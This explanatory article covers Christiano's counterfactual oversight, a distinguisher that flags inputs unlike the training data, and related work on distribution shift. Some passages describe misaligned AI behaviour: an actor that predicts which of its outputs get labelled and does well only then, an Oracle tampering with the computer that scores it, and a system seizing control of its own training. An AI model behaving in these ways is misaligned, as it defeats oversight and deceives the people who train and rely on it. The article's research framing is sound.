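# Training on synthesized data that resembles deployment inputs

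## What train-then-deploy assumes, and how it fails

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples that each pair an input with a label, the correct output for that input. For a spam filter, the inputs are emails and the labels are "spam" and "not spam". For a system that drafts replies to customers, a label may be a whole letter. Training adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels on most of the examples. Developers then hope that it will also produce correct outputs for new, unlabelled inputs.

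How well that works depends on how closely the new inputs resemble the old ones. The distribution of a collection of inputs is how often each kind of input occurs. Most supervised learning methods assume that the training inputs have the same distribution as the deployment inputs, which are those the system receives in real use. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift, and it usually raises error rates. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier that learned to recognize chairs and bikes from photographs and is then given paintings of them. People easily recognize a painted chair, but the classifier's accuracy drops.

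One remedy is to make the training data resemble the deployment inputs, using synthesized examples where real ones are unavailable.

### The usual workflow and its hidden definition

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the wiki Arbital, describes the normal workflow as collecting and labelling data, training a system on it, and deploying the system. In practice, developers also hold back some of the labelled examples, test the trained system on them, and deploy it if it makes few enough errors. But the held-back examples come from the same collection as the training examples, so a good result is evidence only about the kinds of input in that collection, in the same proportions.

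No one in this process writes down what the system should do on every possible input. Labels give the correct output for the inputs that have them. For the rest, developers rely on an unstated definition, which Christiano spelled out in a further post on Arbital, *Synthesizing training data*. Correct behaviour in a new situation is whatever the overseer would have done, or approved of, if that situation had come up during training. The overseer is the person or process whose judgement determines the correct output.

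For most inputs the definition is harmless. A new advertisement for counterfeit watches could easily have been in the spam filter's training set, and someone would have labelled it spam. In a 2016 talk, MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a harder case, in which the training set contains only house cats and dogs and then a picture of a wild cat arrives. The definition still gives an answer, because a labeller shown a picture of a lynx would have called it a cat. But the training examples fit "cat" and "house cat" equally well, and the learner may have no way to tell which the labellers meant.

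Christiano was more concerned with situations that could hardly have appeared in training. He imagined a system that developers retrain every morning on observations from earlier days. It receives an observation tagged "November 29", but the position of the sun shows that the true date is 30 November. It is unclear what the overseer would have said about this observation on the 29th. The system might imagine a person on the 29th who somehow receives data from the next day, predict how someone will label the observation on 1 December, or attribute the sun's position to the weather and treat the tag as correct. Christiano wrote that he was not sure what it should do. He used the date as a convenient stand-in for larger differences between past and future data.

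He found the definition unsatisfying because its "if" may describe something extremely improbable. Two systems can match every label the overseer supplied, pass the same check, and still give different outputs on such an input. More capable systems make this worse, because a system that can recognize inputs from outside the training distribution might behave strangely on exactly those inputs, where training has not constrained it.

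### Origin of the scheme

Christiano wrote "Synthesizing training data" for his blog on Medium, which Arbital later reproduced. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists it among 41 posts, under the description "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". It probably dates from the winter of 2015–16, since its example runs from 29 to 30 November and Christiano last edited the blog's index on 2 February 2016. He was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Kumar's (2016) profile for the Future of Life Institute, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for his project on "Counterfactual Human Oversight". The institute also supported the blog.

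Christiano used "AI control" to mean the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. Arbital's *Scalable AI control* gives his more precise definition, in which AI systems may turn out to be better at serving some other values than at serving human ones, and the goal is to make that difference as small as possible. This is close to what most researchers now call alignment. The phrase has since also come to mean, more narrowly, safeguards meant to get useful work out of AI models even if they are uncooperative and scheming for power, as in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*.

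He wanted methods that would keep working as AI systems became more capable, so he was interested in failures that he considered real but usually manageable at the time. He thought that doing nothing special might well turn out fine, and compared his work to that of a car designer who thinks about crashes without predicting one. He called this particular scheme "not very good", but good enough to suggest that the obstacle is practical, not an impossibility result.

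### Three kinds of failure

Let X be an input and Y its correct label. The joint distribution of labelled examples, P(X, Y), has two parts: P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input. Liu and colleagues define distribution shift as any difference in P(X, Y) between training and use, so a change in either part qualifies. Which part has changed matters a good deal when repairing the training data.

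**Inputs change in frequency.** P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The paintings are an example, since a painted chair is still a chair. Another is a company that opens an office in Brazil, so that Portuguese messages, once rare, become a large part of the mail its spam filter receives. In the extreme case, an input that never occurred in training becomes common.

**The correct answer changes.** P(Y | X) is different for the same input, which engineers often call concept drift. For example, an employee who used to discard a trade newsletter takes a job in that trade and now wants to read it, so the old label is wrong even for an identical message.

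**A cue stops predicting the answer.** Suppose most spam in the training set contained spelling mistakes, and the filter came to rely on them. Then spammers start writing with language models, and the mistakes disappear. A person who reads the whole message would label it as before, so P(Y | X) need not have changed, but the relation between the label and one feature of the input has. Liu and colleagues call such a relation a spurious correlation, meaning that it is not causal and differs between the training data and the data in use.

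Real shifts often combine more than one kind of change. Liu and colleagues treat label shift, a change in how often each label is correct, as its own category. If spam grows from a tenth of all mail to half, the filter receives a different mix of messages, and the best guess about an ambiguous message also changes, because a message with the same vague subject line is now more likely to be spam.

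Christiano named two well-known problems with the standard workflow, tasks that change over time and spurious correlations. He said the standard responses are to keep gathering data after deployment and adjust the system periodically, and to make the training data as similar as possible to the data the system receives in use.

### Changes that AI itself causes

The Arbital post on synthesized data assumes a steady supply of tasks whose distribution drifts over time. For simplicity, Christiano divides time into days, with training in the morning and all the real decisions later in the day. He calls the inputs to those decisions "test" data, meaning deployment inputs, not a held-out set for checking the system. The learning system that makes the decisions, the "actor", predicts what action a human would recommend.

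Christiano thought the most interesting changes between training and deployment were those caused by introducing machine learning systems, and that these were especially hard for traditional techniques to handle. Many ordinary changes have precedents. Christmas shopping differs from shopping in October, for example, but a shop's records include earlier Christmases. Deploying a new AI system makes its training data out of date, because no data from before its release include emails that people wrote with its help or the tricks that spammers devised to get past it.

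The overseers change along with the inputs. In Christiano's example, people on 30 November are working with machine learning systems very slightly more sophisticated than those of the day before. He wanted overseers to use such systems. In a related post on Arbital, he argued that users need to be roughly the intellectual peers of the AI systems he had in mind, and that human capabilities could grow in parallel with the machines' if people used every available technology, including other AI systems. But an overseer with a better assistant may give a better answer to the same question, so the correct label can change as well as the mix of inputs.

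Christiano had to take these changes seriously because he was also considering "bootstrapping" protocols, in which people use today's AI systems to help train tomorrow's. In his model, the assistants at the morning training session run on the system deployed the previous day. He expected the difference between old and new data to be most noticeable in inputs such as those from these sessions, where one AI system helps a human train another, and he expected it to grow as AI systems took on a larger role in the world.

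### A worked example

A change in how often each type of input appears can raise the overall error rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose a system errs on 1% of type A inputs and 40% of type B inputs. If type B makes up 1% of inputs in training and 40% in deployment, and the rest are type A, the overall error rate rises from about 1.4% to 16.6%.

| | Error rate | Share in training | Errors, in points | Share in use | Errors, in points |
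|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1% | 99% | 0.99 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Type B | 40% | 1% | 0.40 | 40% | 16.00 |
| All inputs | | | **1.39%** | | **16.60%** |

The overall error rate is twelve times as high in use as in training. A check before deployment that reported only the overall rate would miss this. The system would make 139 errors on 10,000 held-back examples in the training proportions, and a developer who tolerates a 2% error rate would approve it. Training also gives type B little weight. Halving the type B error rate, from 40% to 20%, lowers the average error rate in training by 0.2 percentage points, about as much as cutting the type A rate from 1% to 0.8%. The same improvement on type B would lower the error rate in use by eight percentage points.

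If the developers know the new proportions, they can correct for them without new data by using importance reweighting. As Liu and colleagues describe it, each training example receives a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in training. A type B example then counts 40 times (0.40 / 0.01) and a type A example about 0.61 times (0.60 / 0.99). The weighted error rate on the old examples is 16.6%, the true figure, and training against the weighted errors pushes the system to improve on type B, which now matters more. But the weights cannot add information, and a training set of 10,000 still has only 100 different examples of type B. If it had none, there would be nothing to reweight, and the developers would have to find or make some.

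Suppose the developers do obtain several thousand labelled type B inputs, and the error rate on that type falls to 5% while type A stays at 1%. The error rate in use drops from 16.6% to 2.6%.

### What better inputs can repair

Better inputs can repair a failure of frequency, as in this example. Each added input needs a label, but the old labels remain correct and the overseer applies the same standard as before. Better inputs can also repair reliance on a cue, if the new examples break the correlation between the cue and the answer. The spam filter needs well-spelled spam and legitimate mail with many spelling mistakes. More misspelled spam would strengthen the filter's reliance on misspellings, and so would synthesized data that reproduce the old correlation.

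When the correct answers change, the overseer has to provide new labels, even for inputs that already have them, because training on realistic inputs with outdated labels would reinforce the outdated answers. In Christiano's daily routine, the overseer labels past observations on the morning of training, so the labels are current up to that point. They won't reflect a change that afternoon until the next morning, unless someone has anticipated it.

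### The parts of the scheme

Christiano starts from counterfactual oversight, in which the overseer labels a random sample of real inputs after the actor has already decided on them. This requires an overseer who stays available and effective for as long as the system runs, and he wanted to remove that requirement. His scheme adds a distinguisher, a model trained to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, which can warn when the two have drifted apart. A synthesizer then generates training inputs that the distinguisher classifies as deployment inputs. It can work from stored inputs from previous days instead of inventing everything. A censor removes details the synthesizer still can't produce, such as a cryptographic signature, from the real inputs before the actor receives them. Christiano also proposed rewarding the synthesizer for realistic inputs on which the actor is likely to fail.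 Anyone who implements the scheme still has to choose the scenarios and their answers, and test whether the actor has improved in kinds of situation absent from its training.

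## Labelling a random sample of real inputs

The most direct way to make training inputs resemble deployment inputs is to train on deployment inputs. On Arbital, Christiano describes the ideal training set as a random subset of the inputs the system receives in use, and says training should ideally continue as long as the system runs. Nobody can label millions of inputs a day by hand, so in counterfactual oversight the overseer labels only a small random fraction. This method needs no synthesized data, so synthesizing data is worthwhile only where counterfactual oversight fails or costs too much.

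### The procedure

Christiano gives the details in a companion post, Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, whose examples are systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. Every decision goes through the same steps:

1. An input arrives, and the actor predicts what the overseer would recommend if someone asked. The system acts on that prediction.
2. A random draw selects the input for labelling with a small, fixed probability. Christiano suggests 0.001%.
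3. If the draw selects the input, the overseer studies it and supplies the correct output, possibly long after the decision.
4. The developers add the input and its label to the training data and update the actor.

The method is "counterfactual" because, for inputs that are not drawn, the actor's output is a prediction of what the overseer would have said if consulted. Every input had a known chance of being drawn for consultation, whereas the hypothetical condition in the usual workflow is improbable.

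Rare consultation also makes careful judgement practical. If the overseer labels 0.001% of decisions, a system that makes a million decisions a day needs about ten labels a day, and the overseer can spend an hour on a choice the system made in a second. Christiano noted that a group of people, or even a democracy, could act as the overseer. An actor that predicts these slow judgements well may do better than a person who decides on the spot, but one that predicts them badly will make mistakes that a person who was present would have caught.

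### Why the two sets of inputs match

Let q be the probability that the draw selects an input, and suppose q is the same whatever the input contains and whatever the actor did with it. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the selected inputs:

P(x | selected) = P(selected | x) · P(x) / P(selected) = q · P(x) / q = P(x)

The selected inputs therefore have the same distribution as all the inputs from that period. The same calculation works for input-output pairs, so the expected error rate on the labelled inputs equals the error rate on all the inputs from the period. A date or the position of the sun can't reveal that an input is from training, because the training inputs were deployment inputs before they were selected.

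The calculation fails if the actor can predict which inputs will be labelled. Suppose the developers label every thousandth message, or only messages that arrive during office hours. An actor that can count messages or tell the time could produce good outputs when a label is likely and arbitrary ones otherwise. Training would never correct the arbitrary outputs, because none of them would be labelled. If the developers draw the sample after the actor has produced its outputs, they remove the simplest way for it to predict the labels, which is to detect the result of a draw that has already happened.

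Christiano considered the full precautions excessive for most purposes, and would have been surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose training cases. He valued the scheme as a check on extreme cases. Before he thought of counterfactual oversight, he had expected that a training process involving humans could not define correct behaviour for sophisticated AI systems, and the scheme largely removed that worry. It also deals with misleading cues. When spammers stop making spelling mistakes, for example, some of their well-spelled messages soon turn up in the labelled sample.

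### What a thousand labels can show

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and an overseer labels a random 0.1% of them, or about 1,000. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that 1,000 random decisions include no failure is (1 − p)^1000, which is 0.05 when p ≈ 0.3%. So if the overseer finds no failures, the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, provided the overseer can recognize a failure. A rate just under 0.3% would still mean almost 3,000 failures a day.

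If n labels include no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. To show that fewer than one decision in a million fails, the developers would need about three million labels without a failure. Collecting them would take more than eight years at this labelling rate, and the system and its inputs would have to stay the same throughout. The table gives the chance that the sample contains at least one failure.

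| Failures per day | Failure rate | Chance that one day's sample contains one | Chance that a year's samples contain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 31% |

If a system fails ten times a day, the problem would probably become apparent within a year, after up to 3,650 failures. That many failures may be acceptable if each one misfiles an email, but not if each one empties a customer's bank account.

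Daniel Kokotajlo raised a sharper version of the problem in the comments on Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020). Suppose developers train a model on N human answers and then use it for 10N more questions from the same pool. The model can't tell training from deployment, but it could randomly give a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N). For large N, such a model has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in deployment. Christiano agreed that random sampling bounds only average quality, and that failures too rare to appear in training need another remedy. One such remedy is to oversample the situations where failures seem likely.

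### Labels that the output can influence

Matching inputs are not enough if the actor's output can affect the label. Suppose a system forecasts a bank run, and the label records whether the run happens. Publishing the forecast may cause the run and so make the forecast correct.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a design for this problem. An Oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and a counterfactual Oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains the mechanism. A subsystem occasionally triggers an "erasure event" that hides the answer from the users. The Oracle always gives the answer that best predicts what will happen if its answer is hidden, so it has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Users who ask about future risks want the opposite, a warning that lets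 them prevent what it predicts.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that this is the same idea as counterfactual oversight, and that "erasure" just means that the draw has selected an episode for training. He named supervised training, learning that never stops, and random selection of training episodes as the three essential characteristics. As part of the supervised training, he wanted the Oracle's output locked away until the label existed, though people could look at the question in the meantime. In the bank forecast example, users go without an answer whenever the draw selects their question. When the label is a judgement of what the system should have done, the overseer can make it from the input alone, without seeing what the actor chose.

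In the discussion below the post, Alex Turner objected that a physical computer still has to compare the output with the label, and a capable Oracle might tamper with that computer. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by adjusting it in small steps to reduce its error, does not optimize for tampering. He classed the danger as a problem of inner alignment, meaning that the trained model may pursue something other than its training objective. Wei Dai then argued that more labels would not solve the problem, because a model that minimizes its real error and one that minimizes the error the computer reports behave identically in every episode where no tampering occurs. Even the first might try to change the label. He wanted a model that would act as if it had no influence on the label even when it had some, which he called "a rather unnatural kind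 of agent".

Another commenter, Ofer, asked whether a model might sacrifice its current score for better scores later. He imagined an algorithm that scrambles the model after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. If the algorithm runs for long enough, it should end up with a model that ensures success in every future episode. Wei Dai answered that gradient descent should push a model away from sacrificing its current score. Ofer accepted this but still thought his own argument applied to evolutionary algorithms. Evan Hubinger thought that models that optimize for later episodes might emerge anyway, because they could be simpler or easier for training to find. None of them offered experiments. If Turner and Hubinger are right, a model can match every label in a perfectly random sample and still pursue the wrong objective.

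### When actions change later inputs

In many systems, each action affects the next input, so a mistake can lead to situations that an expert rarely encounters, as when a driver drifts towards the edge of the road. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the system only on situations that the expert encountered.

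*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes, on average, over a run of T steps, because one mistake may lead to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. For example, a learner that has an error rate of 0.1% but errs at every step after its first mistake makes about 4.9 mistakes on average over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as many. If it recovered at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

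Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), first trains the learner on the expert's own runs. Then the learner takes control, and the expert records the right action for each situation the learner reaches. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat. The extra cost compared with the expert is then about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. When one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again.

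Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because the human expert's laps were all very similar and never showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so the training data had no examples of standing right next to one. Players trained with DAgger learned to free themselves and covered about 3,000 units of stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units. DAgger helped less in handwriting recognition, where the system's earlier outputs affect only a small part of each input. Accuracy there rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

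Counterfactual oversight has the same advantage, because its random sample comes from situations that the actor's own decisions produced. But unlike a fall in the racing game, an actor's mistakes in real use affect real customers.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap between the two methods is smaller than researchers had thought. They analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a model by log(1/p) when it gives probability p to the expert's action. Language models already train this way. With n demonstrations, the expected shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

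8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward in a run and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length of the run does not appear separately. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals the length, so the shortfall grows linearly. The earlier bound had an additional factor for length, which made it quadratic.

The proof compares whole runs. The learner and the expert are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever one is in control. Expert demonstrations are therefore enough to estimate that chance.

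The result requires that the expert always choose the same action in the same situation, that the learner be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and that the learner use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during the learner's runs can do better in general. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the shortfall relative to the total reward, and small text-generation experiments gave similar but more mixed results. The racing game probably violated the second condition, since a simple linear controller is unlikely to reproduce a human driver exactly. The theory also assumes that the environment stays the same. For a large model that can imitate its overseer well, compounding errors may therefore be a weaker reason to label real inputs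 than changes in the outside world.

### When people respond to the system

Some of those changes are responses to the system itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default, which makes default more likely. The bank can retrain on the new data, but the new model changes borrowers' behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues asked under what conditions this process settles.

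They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Each retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. They proved that the sequence converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. After ten rounds, at most about 0.1% of the original distance remains if that ratio is 0.5, and at most about 35% if it is 0.9.

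When a condition fails, retraining may never converge. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also finds no guarantee of convergence if any of the three assumptions fails. Neural networks generally lack the required curvature, so for them the condition is at most a guide.

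A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, either. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on a visible feature, with strength μ, and partly on the forecast, with strength ε. If both strengths are 0.2 and the model's parameter starts at zero, successive retrainings move it to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25. But the average squared error is lowest at 0.33, because a more extreme forecast pushes the outcome towards itself, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Wei Dai's independent labels exclude this self-fulfilling effect.

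Later work relaxes the condition. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo that holds however the data respond to the model. If developers use a suitable online learning algorithm and pick at random among the models from all the rounds, the resulting mixture is approximately stable. But the original framework assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when developers deploy it, which leaves out changes from other sources, such as another company's AI system or the better assistants that Christiano expected overseers to have.

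### Questions the overseer cannot answer unaided

Developers who draw a random sample of inputs still need someone who knows the correct outputs. Christiano considered a case where developers have past questions with known answers, such as forecasts from the last few years, and want answers to new questions about the years to come. The standard approach trains a neural network on the past questions and applies it to the new ones, so the answers depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. Developers could instead pay people to answer a random sample of the new questions and train the network on those answers. People would then extrapolate to the new questions, and the network would only have to imitate them on more questions of the same kind.

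The difficulty is that the past data may contain billions of examples, far more than anyone can read. Christiano therefore proposed to learn a few pages of background assumptions, Z, such as methods for projecting trends and estimates of important quantities. The training process searches for the Z that maximizes

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is a person's judgement of how plausible the assumptions Z are before looking at the data. The function f predicts the probability that a person who accepted Z would assign to y, the known answer to past question x. The sum runs over all the past questions, so the best Z is both plausible and good at explaining the known answers. People then use that Z to label the new questions. One commenter's example was planetary movements, for which Z might be the laws of physics.

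Several other commenters doubted that this removes the problem. One asked whether the problem had just moved back a step, since a neural network still predicts what the humans would say. Christiano answered that developers can label as many of the new questions as they like, and that networks work well when they are trained and used on the same distribution. Charlie Steiner worried that f would store facts about the past data and bypass Z. Christiano replied that f only imitates a person who has read Z, so storing extra facts would not improve the imitation. When asked, he said that an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

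His own, more serious doubt was that to compete with an ordinary neural network, Z might have to look much like the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers it learns in training, which people cannot read. In that case, he wrote, the method was "maybe in some sense just a reframing of the original problem". He had already warned in the post itself that he was far from having a convincing case that the method was feasible.

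### Absent overseers, late labels and final errors

Counterfactual oversight works only while a competent overseer is available, and Christiano wanted to remove this requirement. He also noted on Arbital that responding quickly to a change requires frequent oversight.

Delay can cause harm even when the sample is large enough. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day, labels take a day to arrive, and some change raises the failure rate to 10%. The 1,000 labels will include about 100 failures, so the overseer will notice the problem, but by then the system will have failed 100,000 times. For rare kinds of input, the sample itself is too small. If a kind makes up one input in 10,000, the draw will select one example every ten days on average, and the actor will have almost nothing to learn from. Developers can replay stored conversations, but only those from before the change.

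Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when such delays are tolerable. He calls a situation low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the largest loss that one decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before the system has trained on new data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, relative to an aligned model, to grow no faster than ρk√T. If T increases a hundredfold, this bound increases only tenfold, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Such bounds are provable for convex losses, and Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly.

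The bound is useless if ρk is large compared with everything at stake, as when a single action can erase the only copy of a hospital's records, or an AI system can take control of its own training before anyone retrains it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on continued training to keep the error rate steady during deployment, so it too limits its argument to cases where a disaster would take many bad actions. For higher stakes, the paper suggests applying something like this training to candidate actions before the system carries one out. Labelling an irreversible error can't undo it, so if the system has to get a situation right the first time, the developers need training examples of it before it occurs.

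## Measuring how far training inputs are from deployment inputs

When a system must act on today's inputs before anyone can label them, its developers can train it only on inputs from earlier days. Christiano's post on Arbital addresses this case in stages. In the first stage, the actor trains on old inputs that carry today's date, and the second stage adds the distinguisher.

### Old inputs with today's date

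On the morning of day N, the overseer labels observations from previous days, and the actor trains on them with the tag "day N" attached. For the rest of the day, every real observation also gets the tag "day N" before it reaches the actor. The actor must predict what the overseer would have said if the observation had occurred on an earlier day and come up for labelling that morning. After the morning's training, the system can operate without further oversight.

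A date is useful because the right answer can depend on the day. An employee who changes jobs may want a newsletter that was spam a week earlier. Date tags let the actor learn one answer for the old dates and another for the new ones, instead of receiving contradictory labels for the same message.

The tag no longer distinguishes training observations from real ones, but their content still can. Every training observation tagged "30 November" dates from the 29th or earlier, and every real observation with that tag dates from the 30th. Any visible calendar therefore shows an earlier date than the tag in training and the same date as the tag in use.

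In Christiano's sunlight example, an observation is tagged 29 November, but the sun's position shows that it is the 30th. Under his tagging rule, a real observation from the 30th would be tagged the 30th, but the same difficulty arises because the actor has trained only on observations older than their tags. Suppose the observation is a customer's request for a discount that ends on 29 November. An overseer who trusted the tag and labelled the request on the 29th would approve it. An overseer who labelled it on 1 December would know it had arrived a day late and refuse. If the actor decides that the weather explains the odd sunlight and the request did arrive on the 29th, approval is again correct. All three interpretations fit every training label, so more labels of the same kind can't rule any of them out.

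### Training the distinguisher

Christiano's second proposal is to at least detect such inputs. The distinguisher receives a tagged observation and outputs the probability that it is a deployment input. If the probability is above 99%, the system refuses to act and warns the user that the observation is too far from the training distribution. Otherwise, the system passes the observation to the actor.

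On day N, the distinguisher trains on the training and deployment inputs of all previous days, with the tags they had at the time. An email from 28 November has the tag "28 November" as a deployment example and a later tag as a training example. The distinguisher therefore has to compare the content with the tag. For instance, it can learn that a calendar matching the tag is a sign of deployment, which remains true on dates it has never seen.

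The developers weight the examples so that training and deployment inputs count equally. Otherwise the distinguisher's output would depend on how many inputs of each kind there are. If a system handles 1,000 deployment inputs for every training input, a randomly chosen input comes from deployment with probability 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. A distinguisher that learned this proportion would make the system refuse everything, even if the two kinds of input were identical.

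Each observation appears only once, so that the distinguisher can't memorize which class it belongs to. Christiano suggests splitting past observations at random, using one part to train the actor on a future day and the other to train the distinguisher. In a control experiment in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) drew several sets of images at random from a single dataset and trained a network to tell which set each image came from. The network could succeed only by memorizing individual images, which became infeasible as the number of images grew.

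The actor's training also lags by a day. On day N, it uses training data only up to the morning of day N−1. The distinguisher has no examples from the morning of day N, so an actor trained on them would have more information than the distinguisher about that day's training inputs. It might then recognize a real input and behave strangely without the distinguisher detecting any difference. The delay removes this advantage, but it also makes the actor's newest labels a day older.

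Christiano also considered combining the two models by letting the actor output a special symbol, ⊥, when it is 99% sure that an input comes from deployment. He did not specify the payoffs, but one choice that works is to give ⊥ 1 point on a deployment input and −99 points on a training input. If p is the probability that the input comes from deployment, the expected payoff of ⊥ is p − 99(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 0.99.

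A simpler approach would be to refuse whenever the actor is unsure of its answer, or when its internal representation of an input is far from those of its training inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither method can work reliably. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat, and it may be unsure about a blurry photograph of a cat. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The network had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats, and a standard distance measure ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random image of an airplane, cat or truck only 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Training a distinguisher on both kinds of input rewards it for learning the difference.

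### What the threshold guarantees

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in training, and Q(x) its probability in deployment. With equal weights, an ideal distinguisher outputs

D(x) = Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

and its odds, D(x) / (1 − D(x)), equal Q(x) / P(x). This is a special case of a relation that *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses, in which the ratio of the two probabilities equals the classifier's odds times a known constant. Equal weighting makes the constant 1. The system accepts an input if D(x) ≤ 0.99, which means odds of at most 99 to 1:

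Q(x) ≤ 99 · P(x)

Now let e(x) be the probability that the actor gets x wrong, and ε its average error rate on the training distribution. Summing over the accepted inputs gives

Σ Q(x) e(x) ≤ 99 · Σ P(x) e(x) ≤ 99ε

So errors on accepted inputs affect at most a fraction 99ε of all deployment inputs. For another threshold t, the factor of 99 becomes t / (1 − t).

| Refuse above | Highest ratio Q/P accepted | Bound if training error is 0.01% | Bound if training error is 1% |
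|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.09% | 9% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.99% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 9.99% | none |

If the training error is 0.01%, a 99% threshold ensures that errors occur on less than 1% of deployment inputs. If the training error is 1%, the same threshold gives a bound of 99%, which is nearly useless. A 90% threshold lowers that bound to 9% but causes more refusals. To show that the training error is below 0.01%, developers would need to test about 30,000 held-back examples and find no errors.

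The bound limits errors as a share of all deployment inputs, including those the system refuses. If the system refuses half the inputs, the error rate among the rest can be twice the bound, or 1.98% in the 0.01% case.

Even with a threshold, the system may accept a harmful shift. In the earlier example with two types of input, type B grew from 1% of inputs in training to 40% in use, and the overall error rate rose from 1.39% to 16.6%. An ideal distinguisher gives type B a probability of 40/41, or 97.6%. With a 99% threshold, the system accepts type B, and the error rate stays at 16.6%, well within the bound. With a 90% threshold, the system refuses type B and the remaining errors affect only 0.6% of all inputs, but two customers in five are refused.

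Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on refusals. Their bound on the expected loss, for any k of at least 1, is

α · D_k + k · ε

Here α is the loss from a refusal if the loss from an error is 1, and D_k is the sum of the amounts by which Q(x) exceeds k · P(x). In the paper's analysis, ε is the highest error rate on inputs from the training distribution among all classifiers that fit the training labels. A threshold of 99% corresponds to k = 99. With the two types of input above, D_k is 0.39 for k = 1 and zero for k = 40. If α is 0.1 and ε is 0.01%, the bound is 3.9% for k = 1 and 0.4% for k = 40, so accepting type B is better. If ε is 1.39%, the bounds are 5.3% and 55.6%, so refusing is better. A lenient threshold therefore makes sense only for an actor with very few training errors.

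*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that much earlier theory assumed an upper limit on Q(x) / P(x), because learning under arbitrary shifts is otherwise impossible. Christiano's threshold enforces such a limit by rejecting inputs whose ratio exceeds it.

### What the distinguisher has to get right

The derivation assumes that the distinguisher is calibrated, meaning that when the classes have equal weight, 90% of the inputs it gives a 90% probability of coming from deployment do come from deployment, and likewise for other probabilities. It has to be calibrated on today's inputs, although all its examples come from earlier days. A new kind of input, such as the first emails about a product launched this morning, may not resemble anything the distinguisher has learned to associate with deployment.

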